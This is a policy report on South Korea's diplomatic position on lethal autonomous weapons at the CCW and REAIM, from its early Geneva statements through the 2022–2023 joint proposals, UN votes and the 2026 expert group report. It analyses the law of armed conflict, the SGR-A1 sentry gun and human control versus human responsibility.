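# South Korea's position on lethal autonomous weapons at the CCW and REAIM

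## The talks on autonomous weapons and South Korea's interests in them

No treaty defines "lethal autonomous weapons system" (LAWS), but this report uses the term for a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty, and South Korea has taken part from the start. In September 2024, it also hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul, part of a separate series of meetings on military AI in general. South Korea is usually said to prefer non-binding principles and human responsibility to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its military situation explains much of that preference, but its early statements in Geneva fit this summary less well than its later ones.

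### What makes a weapon autonomous

A machine gun at a border post, fitted with cameras and a motor to aim it, can be remotely operated or autonomous. If it is remotely operated, a soldier watches the video from the safety of a bunker, chooses each target and presses the trigger. If it is autonomous, software compares the sensor readings with a stored pattern, such as the shape and heat of a walking person, and fires the gun when the two match. The person who switched it on does not know whom it will shoot, or when. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a briefing by the coalition of campaign groups Stop Killer Robots, makes the same distinction between weapons that apply force in response to sensor inputs and weapons for which a person sets the specific place and moment. Sensor-triggered weapons have existed for years. Most are defensive, and many are fixed in one spot with the operator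 close by.

Engineers and soldiers use two terms for the arrangements in between. A gun with a human "in the loop" alerts an operator and waits for a command to fire, while a gun with a human "on the loop" can fire by itself as an operator watches and can switch it off. One weapon may offer both modes, which is partly why outsiders find it so hard to establish what a given weapon can do.

### The convention and its rules

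States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and the restrictions on weapons ranging from landmines to incendiaries are in five protocols, which states can join selectively. Campaigners often cite Protocol IV of 1995 because it banned blinding lasers pre-emptively. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

The difficulty is that the parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, followed the first meetings closely. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2014) points out that a single objection could have stopped even the modest decision of November 2013 to hold four days of informal talks. After three rounds of those talks, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017.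 Despite the name, its members are state delegations. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, describes two decades of earlier groups of this kind on mines, cluster munitions and other weapons, which were also open to NGOs and to states outside the convention.

Much of the argument in Geneva concerns three rules on attacks in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Precautions requires attackers to take every feasible step to check the target and spare civilians. At the 2014 meeting, the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that machines had no reliable method for applying distinction, and that proportionality requires an experienced commander's judgement because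 no formula can weigh lives against military advantage. The lawyer Marco Sassòli replied that computers might one day tell civilians from combatants as well as soldiers do, and that robots do not commit rape. If Sharkey is right about the foreseeable future, existing law already prohibits many uses of autonomous weapons, but it remains unsettled whether states need a new treaty to make that explicit.

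States also disagree about what form an agreement should take. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists legally binding instruments, codes of conduct and political statements among the possible outputs. Only the first creates legal obligations for the states that join it, though the other two may shape what governments expect of each other.

Since about 2021, many delegations have based their proposals on a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where, for how long and against what they may operate. The effect of such a proposal depends mostly on which weapons fall into the first tier. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning unpredictable systems and those that target people, which would cover weapons that some states consider lawful. A first tier limited to weapons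 that cannot be used in line with IHL would, on its face, ban only what the law already forbids. A two-tier text can be binding or non-binding, so a state's support for the approach is little indication of whether it wants a treaty.

By 2021, the only substantive text that all parties had accepted was a list of eleven non-binding guiding principles, which they endorsed in 2019. Under the first, IHL applies fully to these weapons. Under the second, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and this applies throughout the weapon's life cycle. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. Others cover legal reviews of new weapons, safeguards against hacking and theft, and the need to avoid describing machines as if they were people. Two principles near the end matter for South Korea. One is that measures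 under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The other, which is last on the list, is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject and seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

Human responsibility in this sense is a weaker requirement than human control, often called "meaningful human control", which requires that people be able to direct, limit or stop a weapon's use of force. A commander who launches a weapon that then searches for targets on its own for hours is responsible for the launch and answerable for the result, but may have no control over which target it hits. The 2019 principles require human responsibility but leave human control largely open to interpretation.

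### The border, the army and the arms industry

South Korea enters these talks with an armistice rather than a peace treaty on its northern border. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green 2015), an essay by a researcher at a Washington think tank, puts the demilitarized zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas at 250 kilometres long and about 35 miles (56 kilometres) from Seoul. Thousands of soldiers guard it, but fewer are available each year. The armed forces had about 450,000 active troops in mid-2025, a fifth fewer than in 2019. Over the same period, the number of 20-year-old men, the core of the conscript pool, fell by some 30 per cent to about 230,000. To the defence ministry in Seoul, machines that watch a fence or clear a minefield look like a way to keep the border guarded at all.

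South Korea was also the world's tenth-largest exporter of major weapons in 2020–24, with 2.2 per cent of the total. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Austero, Lubang and colleagues (2020) expect Asia to divide into producers and buyers of autonomous weapons, and they place South Korea among the countries likely to keep spending on the technology. South Korea would therefore lose more than most of its neighbours from a treaty that banned whole classes of weapons.

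South Korea also has to consider its alliance with the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops in the country under a 1953 defence treaty. In 2016 the two governments agreed to look for new ways to counter North Korea, including joint work on robotics and autonomous technologies. The United States has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons throughout the talks. If South Korea signed one, it would have to consider how it affected the weapons that US forces bring to the peninsula.

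South Korea's defence ministry opened a Defence AI Centre in April 2024 within the Agency for Defence Development, the state's weapons laboratory. In September 2025 the ministry announced a plan to train 500,000 "drone warriors" and to buy about 11,000 commercial training drones in 2026. People fly these drones, so they are not autonomous weapons, but the plan shows where an army short of recruits is putting its effort. In its 2025 submission to the UN, South Korea said AI had "extraordinary potential" to transform military affairs, in areas including decision-making, intelligence, logistics, surveillance and command.

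### The sentry gun and the Harpy

The SGR-A1, a 2006 sentry gun that Samsung Techwin built with Korea University, made South Korea notorious in this debate. According to Velez-Green, it has low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software, and can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile at night. It can give a warning and recognise a gesture of surrender. Its light machine gun has a range of 800 metres. The army reportedly first tested it in the DMZ in 2010.

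Sources disagree on whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a human command, and there is less evidence than the number of articles suggests. Samsung denied it in 2007, when it insisted that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and again in 2010, when its spokesperson Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots could watch automatically but could not fire automatically. Velez-Green cites contrary claims from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, several press stories, and a report that California Polytechnic State University wrote for the US Navy's research office. Velez-Green also notes that in 2007 the head of the design team said a human, not the robot, *should* take the final decision to shoot, and infers that the robot could. This inference is weak, because an engineer might say the same of a gun with no automatic mode. *Killer Robots and South Korea*, a 2020 factsheet by the peace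 campaign Korea Peace Now, states that various sources "confirmed" the autonomous mode, but it adds little because the sources it links are largely those Velez-Green had already listed. Velez-Green leans towards believing in the mode but concedes that no outsider can be sure. No one has produced evidence that an SGR-A1 ever fired at a person on its own.

Velez-Green mainly argues that such a gun would be a good thing. Operators who must approve each shot could not keep up with waves of attackers or several intrusions at once. A gun that needs only supervision to fire could, and a defence that is harder to overrun makes an invasion less tempting. Velez-Green also argues that the danger to civilians would be small because there are none in the DMZ. Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human there as an enemy for the same reason.

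This is the best case for autonomy that South Korea's geography offers, but it has weaknesses. A farming village, Daeseong-dong, lies inside the southern half of the zone, and North Korean soldiers occasionally cross on foot to defect, as one did in August 2024. Velez-Green also concedes that an operator would probably be too late to save the first person the gun wrongly shot. Deterrence also requires North Korea to believe that the gun can fire autonomously. Velez-Green thinks that neither Samsung nor Seoul could risk admitting to an autonomous mode, so Pyongyang would have only press reports to go on.

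The Harpy is a much clearer example, though it has drawn far less attention. According to Korea Peace Now, South Korea bought 100 of them from Israel in 1997. The Harpy is a loitering weapon, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives on a target. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) explains that weapons of this type fly to a pre-set area, switch on a seeker that listens for radar signals, and attack a radar that fits their instructions, without an operator approving the strike. SIPRI found only four operational loitering weapons that could do all this autonomously, and the Harpy, the oldest, could operate only this way. It targets radars rather than people, which makes distinction easier, though a radar may have a crew. It still meets the working definition of an autonomous weapon, and South Korea bought it about sixteen years before first speaking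 on the subject in Geneva.

### What South Korea said, from 2013 to 2021

South Korea first took a public position in November 2013 and made a fuller statement at the first experts' meeting in May 2014. In Wareham's summary, it asked for an "objective review of relevant technology" and a common understanding of terms. It warned against restrictions on robots for peaceful purposes and pointed to the military robots that protect soldiers and clear explosives. It also acknowledged that autonomous weapons could pose challenges to IHL and announced that it was drawing up an ethics charter for robotics. Wareham put South Korea among the states whose nuanced statements did not reveal a national position, which seems right. *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, also lists a talk on military robots by the director of the Unmanned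 Technology Center at South Korea's Agency for Defence Development.

South Korea was bolder in 2015. Its ambassador, Ahn Youngjip, chaired a session on technology with both civilian and military uses, and its delegation said it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control" because the machines might malfunction, nobody might be accountable, and there were ethical concerns. Wareham counted South Korea among the states interested in making meaningful human control a central idea for the talks. France found the phrase too vague, and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". South Korea was therefore closer to the advocates of human control than summaries of its position usually suggest, but it did not call for a ban, and its statement did not commit it to any action.

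On 20 February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading state university, opened a research centre on AI and defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Hanwha had bought Samsung Techwin, the maker of the sentry gun, in 2015. The centre's four projects covered AI for command decisions, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and object tracking and recognition. Press reports said it would develop autonomous weapons. In a letter to the foreign minister on 5 March, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted the government's 2015 statement, asked the government to explain the centre at the next expert group meeting, and urged it to pass a national law against fully autonomous weapons.

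In April more than 50 researchers from other countries, organised by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, announced a boycott of KAIST. The university's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied at once that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons and would do no research contrary to human dignity, including on autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. Walsh called off the boycott within days. The researchers had got what they asked for, but the promise ruled out only one kind of weapon and did not commit the government. It also cancelled none of the four projects, and software that tracks and recognises objects can be used in a rescue drone or a sentry gun.

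By 2019 the government's language had become more guarded. It accepted that autonomous weapons posed "potentially grave challenges" that called for a concerted response and, as Korea Peace Now quotes it, committed to joining efforts "in the long-term to develop realistic international norms". The words "long-term" and "realistic" suggest that it was in no hurry for a treaty, and "norms" leaves open whether the rules would be binding. That year South Korea also joined the consensus on the guiding principles, which protect peaceful uses of the technology much as it had asked in 2014.

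South Korea's preference for the CCW has since grown stronger. The 2019 principles call the convention an appropriate framework, but in a paper for the parties' meeting of November 2024, South Korea called the expert group "the most appropriate forum" for developing rules on these weapons (Republic of Korea, 2024). In a further paper, it praised the convention's flexibility in adapting to changes in security conditions (Republic of Korea, 2025). The CCW decides by consensus, so by preferring this forum South Korea also favours rules that the United States, Russia and every other party can accept.

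In 2021 the expert group met three times to prepare recommendations for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference that December. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that South Korea spoke in August on all four main topics, including international humanitarian law and military applications, and again in the autumn and in December. The group could not agree on substantive recommendations. Many states wanted the conference to open negotiations on a binding instrument, but Russia, India and the United States opposed this, which prevented consensus. The conference instead gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and work out possible measures by consensus. South Korea and five other states submitted a joint text for those meetings.

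## What the joint proposals of 2022 and 2023 would require

South Korea wrote *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* with Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the six submitted it in March 2022. In 2023 they reworked much of it into *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*. Both documents are far more specific than South Korea's own working papers for the CCW parties, so they are the best evidence of which rules it would accept.

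### The Principles and Good Practices

The official version, dated 8 August 2022, has 36 paragraphs. Many repeat or adapt sentences that the expert group had already agreed on, citing the report each came from, and all eleven guiding principles appear near the beginning. This made the text hard to oppose, since a delegation that objected would often be rejecting language it had already accepted. The new material is mostly in the rules on design and the lists of good practices.

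In paragraph 11, the six states wrote that their principles may be especially relevant when an operator relies on autonomous functions to select and engage targets with lethal force and has not identified a specific target before activation. That description covers a loitering weapon sent to search an area for anything that matches its instructions, but not a missile that steers itself to a ship its crew has chosen. The states did not define an autonomous weapon, and they avoided a technical threshold because, as the expert group had concluded in 2018, autonomy exists on a spectrum and ideas of it change with the technology.

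Paragraph 16 rules out any use of a weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot be used in line with IHL. Paragraph 17 turns this into rules for designers. They must not design a weapon to attack or terrorise civilians, or to cause incidental civilian harm that would "invariably" be excessive. They must not design its autonomous functions for attacks for which the human command would not be responsible, and they must develop the weapon so that people can anticipate and control its effects as far as distinction and proportionality require. The word "invariably" makes the rule on incidental harm easy to satisfy, because a weapon that would cause excessive harm in any town could still pass if it would not do so in a desert or on the open sea.

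Paragraphs 22 to 24 repeat the guiding principle on human responsibility and add that IHL places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines. A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do with an autonomous weapon, so a government could not disown an unlawful attack by arguing that software chose the target.

Paragraphs 25 and 26, on how people and machines interact, are less strict. They list twelve practices that "can strengthen" compliance, including realistic testing, training, controls that operators readily understand, rules of engagement, and the investigation of incidents. None of them requires a person to watch the weapon while it operates or to be able to stop it.

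Before a state acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Paragraphs 27 to 30 repeat this duty and set out what a good review considers, such as the weapon's limitations and the army's plans for it. But each state chooses its own method, and sharing good practice is voluntary. When the United Nations (2024) collected governments' views on autonomous weapons, New Zealand pointed out that such reviews have no common standards and that states need not share the results. It also questioned how reliably a review could assess what an autonomous weapon would do on a given occasion.

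Paragraph 35 comes closest to limiting use. Under it, states "can" restrict the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and fit munitions with self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms, but they are not required to. Under paragraph 36, the parties "intend to" implement the whole document "as appropriate" in their national systems. A government could therefore endorse the text and change nothing without clearly breaking a promise.

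### From principles to draft articles

The United States circulated the draft articles on 6 March 2023, the first day of that year's talks, according to a statement the next day by the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament (2023). The version of 13 March has seven articles. Unlike the 2022 text, it includes a working definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any system that can find, choose and lethally attack targets by itself after activation.

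Article 1 of the 2023 proposal keeps the 2022 design prohibitions almost unchanged. It adds that developers should test the weapon rigorously, review its legality and consider limits on its targets, duration and area. The 2022 proposal required human judgements in good faith. Under Article 2, a soldier who relies on autonomous functions must also exercise due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

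In 2022 the sponsors only restated the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, adding a reference to autonomous weapons. In Articles 3 to 5 of the 2023 proposal, they specified what a commander must intend, weigh and consider under each rule. Article 6, on accountability, calls for training in the law, domestic law under which a state can hold its personnel to account, a responsible chain of command, and the reporting and investigation of possible violations. Under Article 7, the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation".

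Some changes in 2023 weakened the text. The 2022 proportionality rule required that expected civilian harm not be excessive. Article 4 now prohibits a commander from using the weapon after having "assessed" that the harm will be excessive, which on its own would not prohibit use by a commander who never made a proper assessment. An annex retains the stricter wording and Article 2 requires due diligence, so this may be a drafting accident. The provisions on state responsibility, protection against hacking and the risk of proliferation also moved to the annexes. Article 5 adds that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon where that would itself be a feasible precaution, a new point in favour of autonomy.

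UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a second revision of the articles in 2023, with Poland as a seventh sponsor. Reaching Critical Will records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by the time the sponsors tabled the articles again in 2024. Czechia became the eleventh sponsor in 2025. The title stayed the same throughout, but the lists do not show whether the wording changed. UNODA lists no new version among the expert group's working papers for 2026.

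### A sentry gun on a closed border

Suppose an army mounts a machine gun on a fence, facing a strip of land it has closed to everyone. An officer switches the gun on at dusk. When it detects a person, it broadcasts a warning and fires if the person keeps coming, without anyone approving the shot. Such a gun would meet both the description in paragraph 11 and the 2023 definition. Press reports have alleged that the SGR-A1 works in much the same way.

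Article 1 would probably not prohibit the sentry gun, because its designers did not mean it to shoot civilians and it could be used lawfully in a strip that held only enemy soldiers. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or excluded and often under human supervision. The sentry gun's surroundings are also empty of civilians, but it is a harder case because it fires at people.

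Under Article 3, the commander must then intend either to strike military objectives, such as enemy soldiers, or to operate the gun within a location that is itself a military objective, in order to keep enemy forces out. A strip of land can be a military objective if denying it to the enemy offers a definite military advantage. The second option suits a border, and it requires the gun to be reliable enough for its force "to remain within such locations". Read literally, this is a test of where the bullets go, and a gun that could not tell a soldier from a lost farmer would pass, which the drafters may not have intended. The ordinary rule of distinction would still protect the farmer, since Article 7 leaves it intact, but the measure meant to put the rule into practice would add nothing to that protection.

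Next comes proportionality. Under Article 4, the commander should consider the information available, which may include:

- whether civilians are likely to be in the strip, and at what hours
- how many enemy soldiers the gun is likely to meet
- how well it identifies them
- how dangerous its fire is to any civilians nearby
- whether precautions such as the warning work
- what the gun does to protect friendly forces or civilians.

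Suppose patrols recorded three civilians straying into the strip last year, and the gun failed to recognise one surrender in twenty during tests. The commander should consider both figures, but no article sets a limit on mistakes or assigns anyone to check the commander's reasoning. None of the seven articles mentions surrender, although a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target.

Article 5 gives examples of precautions that may be feasible, including changing the hours of operation, giving warnings, monitoring the gun and choosing different munitions. An officer could therefore decide that monitoring was not feasible because there were too few soldiers to watch the screens. That excuse would be plausible in South Korea's army, which is short of conscripts.

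Article 2 provides the best argument against leaving the gun on automatic. If the gun also has a remote mode, in which a soldier presses the trigger, the commander has an alternative. There may be no time to use it during a massed assault, which is Velez-Green's case for autonomy. But there is time when one person walks slowly towards the fence at night, and relying on the software then would be hard to defend as due diligence. The commander, however, has to choose the mode at dusk, without knowing which situation will arise.

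The draft articles deal only with armed conflict, but shooting the lone walker may count as law enforcement if the person is a smuggler or a defector. Human rights law sets stricter requirements on the use of force in law enforcement, as the Netherlands told the United Nations. Because the two Koreas have only an armistice, lawyers could disagree about which body of law applies.

### Responsibility and control

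If the gun kills a farmer, human responsibility means that somebody answers for the death, whether the officer who switched the gun on, the commander who authorised automatic fire or the state. Human control means that somebody could have prevented the death. An army can have control without responsibility, for example if a soldier approves every shot but nobody investigates civilian deaths. Control can also be a formality, and the Netherlands still counts a weapon as autonomous if the human input it needs after activation is "merely nominal".

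Both joint texts require human responsibility for attacks, but they require control only in a more limited sense. Designers may not build a weapon for attacks that nobody in command would answer for, and under the 2022 text people must remain accountable "at all times" for decisions on the use of force. Developers must make sure that people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, but only as far as distinction and proportionality demand in the circumstances. Both texts also call for a responsible chain of human command and control, but an officer in charge of a sentry gun belongs to such a chain even when asleep. An annex to the draft articles repeats an expert group's 2018 conclusion that human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", where possible or feasible, so an off switch is optional. Neither text uses the phrase "meaningful human control".

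Other delegations asked for more than the joint proposals did. In *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Anand and Puscas (2023) compared the proposals before the expert group. They found that Chile and Mexico, and separately a group of 23 delegations that included Austria and Switzerland, considered human control essential to compliance with IHL. In 2015 South Korea had been wary of weapons that "remove meaningful human control", but in 2022 it sponsored a text under which an army could lawfully use some such weapons. This was not quite a reversal, since a government can be wary of a lawful weapon, but the text set a weaker standard than the one South Korea had once stressed. The words "human judgement and control" were still in dispute in 2026.

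### Is it useful to restate the law?

The main objection to the joint texts is that they prohibit only what is already unlawful. Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, made the same complaint about the expert group's May 2023 report in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). He called its main conclusion, that states must not use these weapons if they are incapable of use in compliance with IHL, a "circular formulation". Article 1 contains nearly the same formula, so the criticism applies to it as well, and Article 7 more or less acknowledges that the prohibition adds nothing to existing law.

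Chile and Mexico raised a deeper objection, summarised by Anand and Puscas, that existing law is insufficient because its rules on force date from a time when people made the value judgements at the moment of attack. If so, restating the rules cannot make the law sufficient. The sentry gun's commander makes those judgements hours in advance, about people who have not yet arrived.

In July 2022 eight states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a binding alternative, a draft sixth protocol to the CCW. It too would ban weapons that cannot be used in line with IHL, but it would also ban those with autonomous functions designed for attacks outside meaningful human control, and those that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants who are out of action. The last ban would cover a sentry gun that could not recognise surrender. The ban on attacks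 outside human control would probably cover an unsupervised one, though much would depend on what "meaningful" meant. States that joined would meet and report on their compliance every year. Its weakness is that the CCW parties would have to adopt it by consensus, and any state could then decline to join.

The sponsors of the joint texts reply that governments should begin with the law they all accept. In written answers to the news site Breaking Defense, the US State Department (2023) argued that treaty negotiations were likely to fail because delegations still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. It urged governments that wanted a treaty to support the 2022 proposal as an intermediate step, and noted that states could implement it immediately. Japan expected many countries to support the draft articles, and noted that their basic prohibition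 repeated wording the parties had accepted in December 2021. But in a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said that IHL already provides the framework of prohibitions and regulations for these weapons. If so, the purpose of a later treaty is unclear, and supporters of one have reason to doubt that the intermediate step would lead to it.

There is some evidence that modest wording can win consensus. Russia, China and India all accepted the report that Moyes criticised, which provided for limits, "where necessary", on targets, duration, area and scale, much like those in paragraph 35. The sponsors were not solely responsible for this, because other delegations had also called for limits on use. The draft articles had attracted only five new supporters by 2025, all of them NATO members in central and eastern Europe.

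A modest prohibition could also be binding. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, the Netherlands wanted a treaty, preferably a CCW protocol, to ban weapons that cannot be used in line with IHL. Norway argued that a prohibition must be binding to be meaningful. Both governments accept much of Article 1, so they differ with the sponsors mainly over legal form. A treaty could clarify the law just as well, so the need for clarity does not explain Article 7.

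### What South Korea said for itself

South Korea sponsored every version from 2022 to 2025, so it is fair to hold it to the wording. But the arguments for that wording quoted above came from the United States and Japan, and South Korea may not share all of them. Its signature is also weak evidence of its preferences. In May 2023, while the draft articles were under consideration, it was one of 52 states that backed Germany and the Philippines' *Translating the Progress at the GGE LAWS into a Substantive Outcome* (2023), a joint statement to the expert group. The 52 included treaty supporters such as Austria and Mexico.

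South Korea mentioned neither joint proposal in the working papers it submitted alone for the parties' meetings of November 2024 and November 2025. In the 2024 paper, it called the chair's "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible instrument, "highly valuable and constructive" and looked forward to further work on it. The parties had deliberately left open whether that instrument would be binding.

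## South Korea in the UN negotiations from 2023 to 2026

The parties left that question open in November 2023, when they gave the expert group a new three-year mandate. The group was to work out, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures, and report to the Review Conference in late 2026. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament called this a "carefully crafted formula". Elements are parts that states could build into an agreement, such as a definition, a prohibition or a rule on training. Governments that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as its first draft, and those that opposed one could work on the same text without accepting that a treaty should follow.

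### How the chair drafted the rolling text

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group throughout. He described the drafting at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. At the second session of 2024, he introduced a first text that combined states' proposals from the first session with the group's earlier conclusions. Delegations then argued over the wording, and he revised it repeatedly for two and a half years. The group met formally for 30 days, and he held many informal consultations in between.

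The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any delegation could therefore reopen a settled paragraph until the last night, and several delegations did so in September 2026.

### The submission of May 2024

South Korea gave its fullest account of its position on 24 May 2024, in a reply to the UN Secretary-General that appears in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It supported a two-tier approach, in which weapons that by their nature cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law "should be prohibited" and states should keep discussing how to regulate the rest. It proposed training, data protection, a responsible chain of human command and control across a weapon's life cycle, and exchanges of experience between governments.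 It also said that the work had to be "practical, realistic and pragmatic" and that the expert group should remain the "central and unique forum" for it.

In its reply to the UN Secretary-General, South Korea wrote that "a degree of human involvement is not necessarily a requirement" for complying with IHL, because the answer depends on the case. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with its call for a human chain of command. South Korea probably meant that the law sets no fixed amount of human involvement for every attack. For example, an interceptor that shoots down missiles over open sea may need less supervision than a gun facing a village. Even so, the sentence differs greatly from South Korea's 2015 statement on meaningful human control. In its reply, Russia called human control over these weapons an important limitation, although it wanted each state to choose the form of control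 and saw no need for new restrictions.

In the submission, South Korea also wrote that the second revision of the draft articles, from 2023, defined its "basic position" well. This is a much stronger endorsement than signing a joint paper, so the gaps in the articles, including the optional off switch, are a fair guide to what South Korea was prepared to accept in 2024.

South Korea did not say whether the prohibition should be binding. Japan, a fellow sponsor of the draft articles, was more direct in its reply. It wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

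### Votes in New York and warnings in Geneva

While the expert group worked in Geneva, Austria and other states took the subject to the General Assembly in New York, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does. CADE covers the first vote in *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Stop Killer Robots covers the next two in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and 日本時事新聞 covers the vote of 29 October 2026.

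| Year | First Committee vote | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against | All states should be able to join talks in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against | The CCW should complete the elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | The CCW parties should move to negotiations |

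According to the United Nations, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 text when the full Assembly took it up that December. The five opponents in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. South Korea did not oppose the 2024 text, and it did not join its ally, the United States, in opposing the 2026 text, even though that text called for negotiations. It is not known to have opposed the texts of 2023 or 2025. Few states abstained, so it most likely voted in favour.

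South Korea did have reservations about the new consultations in New York. Its November 2024 paper referred to a joint explanation of vote for its detailed view, but the paper also indicates its main concern, that New York should support the expert group in Geneva and not replace it. South Korea looked forward to the New York meeting as something that would "contribute to the fulfilment of the mandate" of the group. It welcomed in den Bosch's efforts as chair to brief states outside the CCW, and it backed the "Friends of the Chair", delegates he had enlisted to help with consultations.

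South Korea's tone was sharper a year later. In September 2025, Brazil had told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. South Korea did not name Brazil in its paper for the parties' meeting that November, but wrote that the group should concentrate on its mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". For the way forward, it pointed to another joint statement, an explanation of position in the First Committee. The warning was presumably aimed at the states that wanted to start negotiating before the mandate ran out. South Korea was objecting to their timing and method, which leaves open whether it would accept a treaty that the major powers had agreed to.

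Support for negotiations kept growing. By September 2026, 76 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the elements, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a project that monitors governments' positions. Seventy of these states were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

### What survived the final session

South Korea became one of the most active delegations in the group's last year. Automated Decision Research lists it eighth by number of interventions in March 2026. By the morning of 4 September, the last day of the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. These counts show how hard South Korea worked on the text, but not which parts it wanted to keep or remove.

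The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. This description excludes weapons if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the moment. It would therefore exclude a remotely fired sentry gun but would probably include a Harpy, which selects a radar to attack by itself. The exclusion resembles the test in paragraph 11 of the 2022 proposal that South Korea co-wrote.

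Many of the agreed measures already appeared in the guiding principles and the joint proposals, such as human responsibility, a human chain of command and appropriate limits on targets, duration, area and scale. States should also make it possible to stop a weapon where feasible, and guard against biased data and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Earlier drafts had gone further. Three losses matter most:

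- **Predictability.** According to 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that a ban on weapons with unpredictable behaviour had wide support but did not reach the final text. What remains is a weaker requirement, that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.
- **Traceability.** This is the ability to reconstruct afterwards why a weapon struck what it struck. If a sentry gun kills a farmer and keeps no usable record, investigators may never learn whether the sensor, the software or the officer was at fault.
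- **The number of engagements.** A cap would have limited how many attacks a weapon could make after a single activation. The general reference to scale survives, but it gives a commander no such count to respect.

France told the preparatory meeting that the group also needed more work on legal reviews of modified weapons and on limiting a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The second gap may prove serious because a review before purchase is of little use if the weapon later behaves differently.

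Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute, but did not name them. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who reports on the talks from Geneva, holds those two governments responsible for weakening the report. Neither Austria nor Løvold connects South Korea with the deletions.

### Human judgement and control

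Delegations disagreed most over how to describe the role humans must play. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control", which does not appear in existing IHL treaties, and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026) records in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that many delegations found this wording too weak to protect civilians. In response to the legal objection to "human control", Pakistan said that the age of a phrase mattered less than whether the safeguard could meet the challenges of this century.

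The difference between judgement and control matters in practice. An officer who studies a map, checks the forecast and launches a loitering weapon has used judgement and may have taken great care. If the weapon encounters an unexpected school bus an hour later, the officer might still be able to turn it back with control over the weapon, at least if that control includes a working link.

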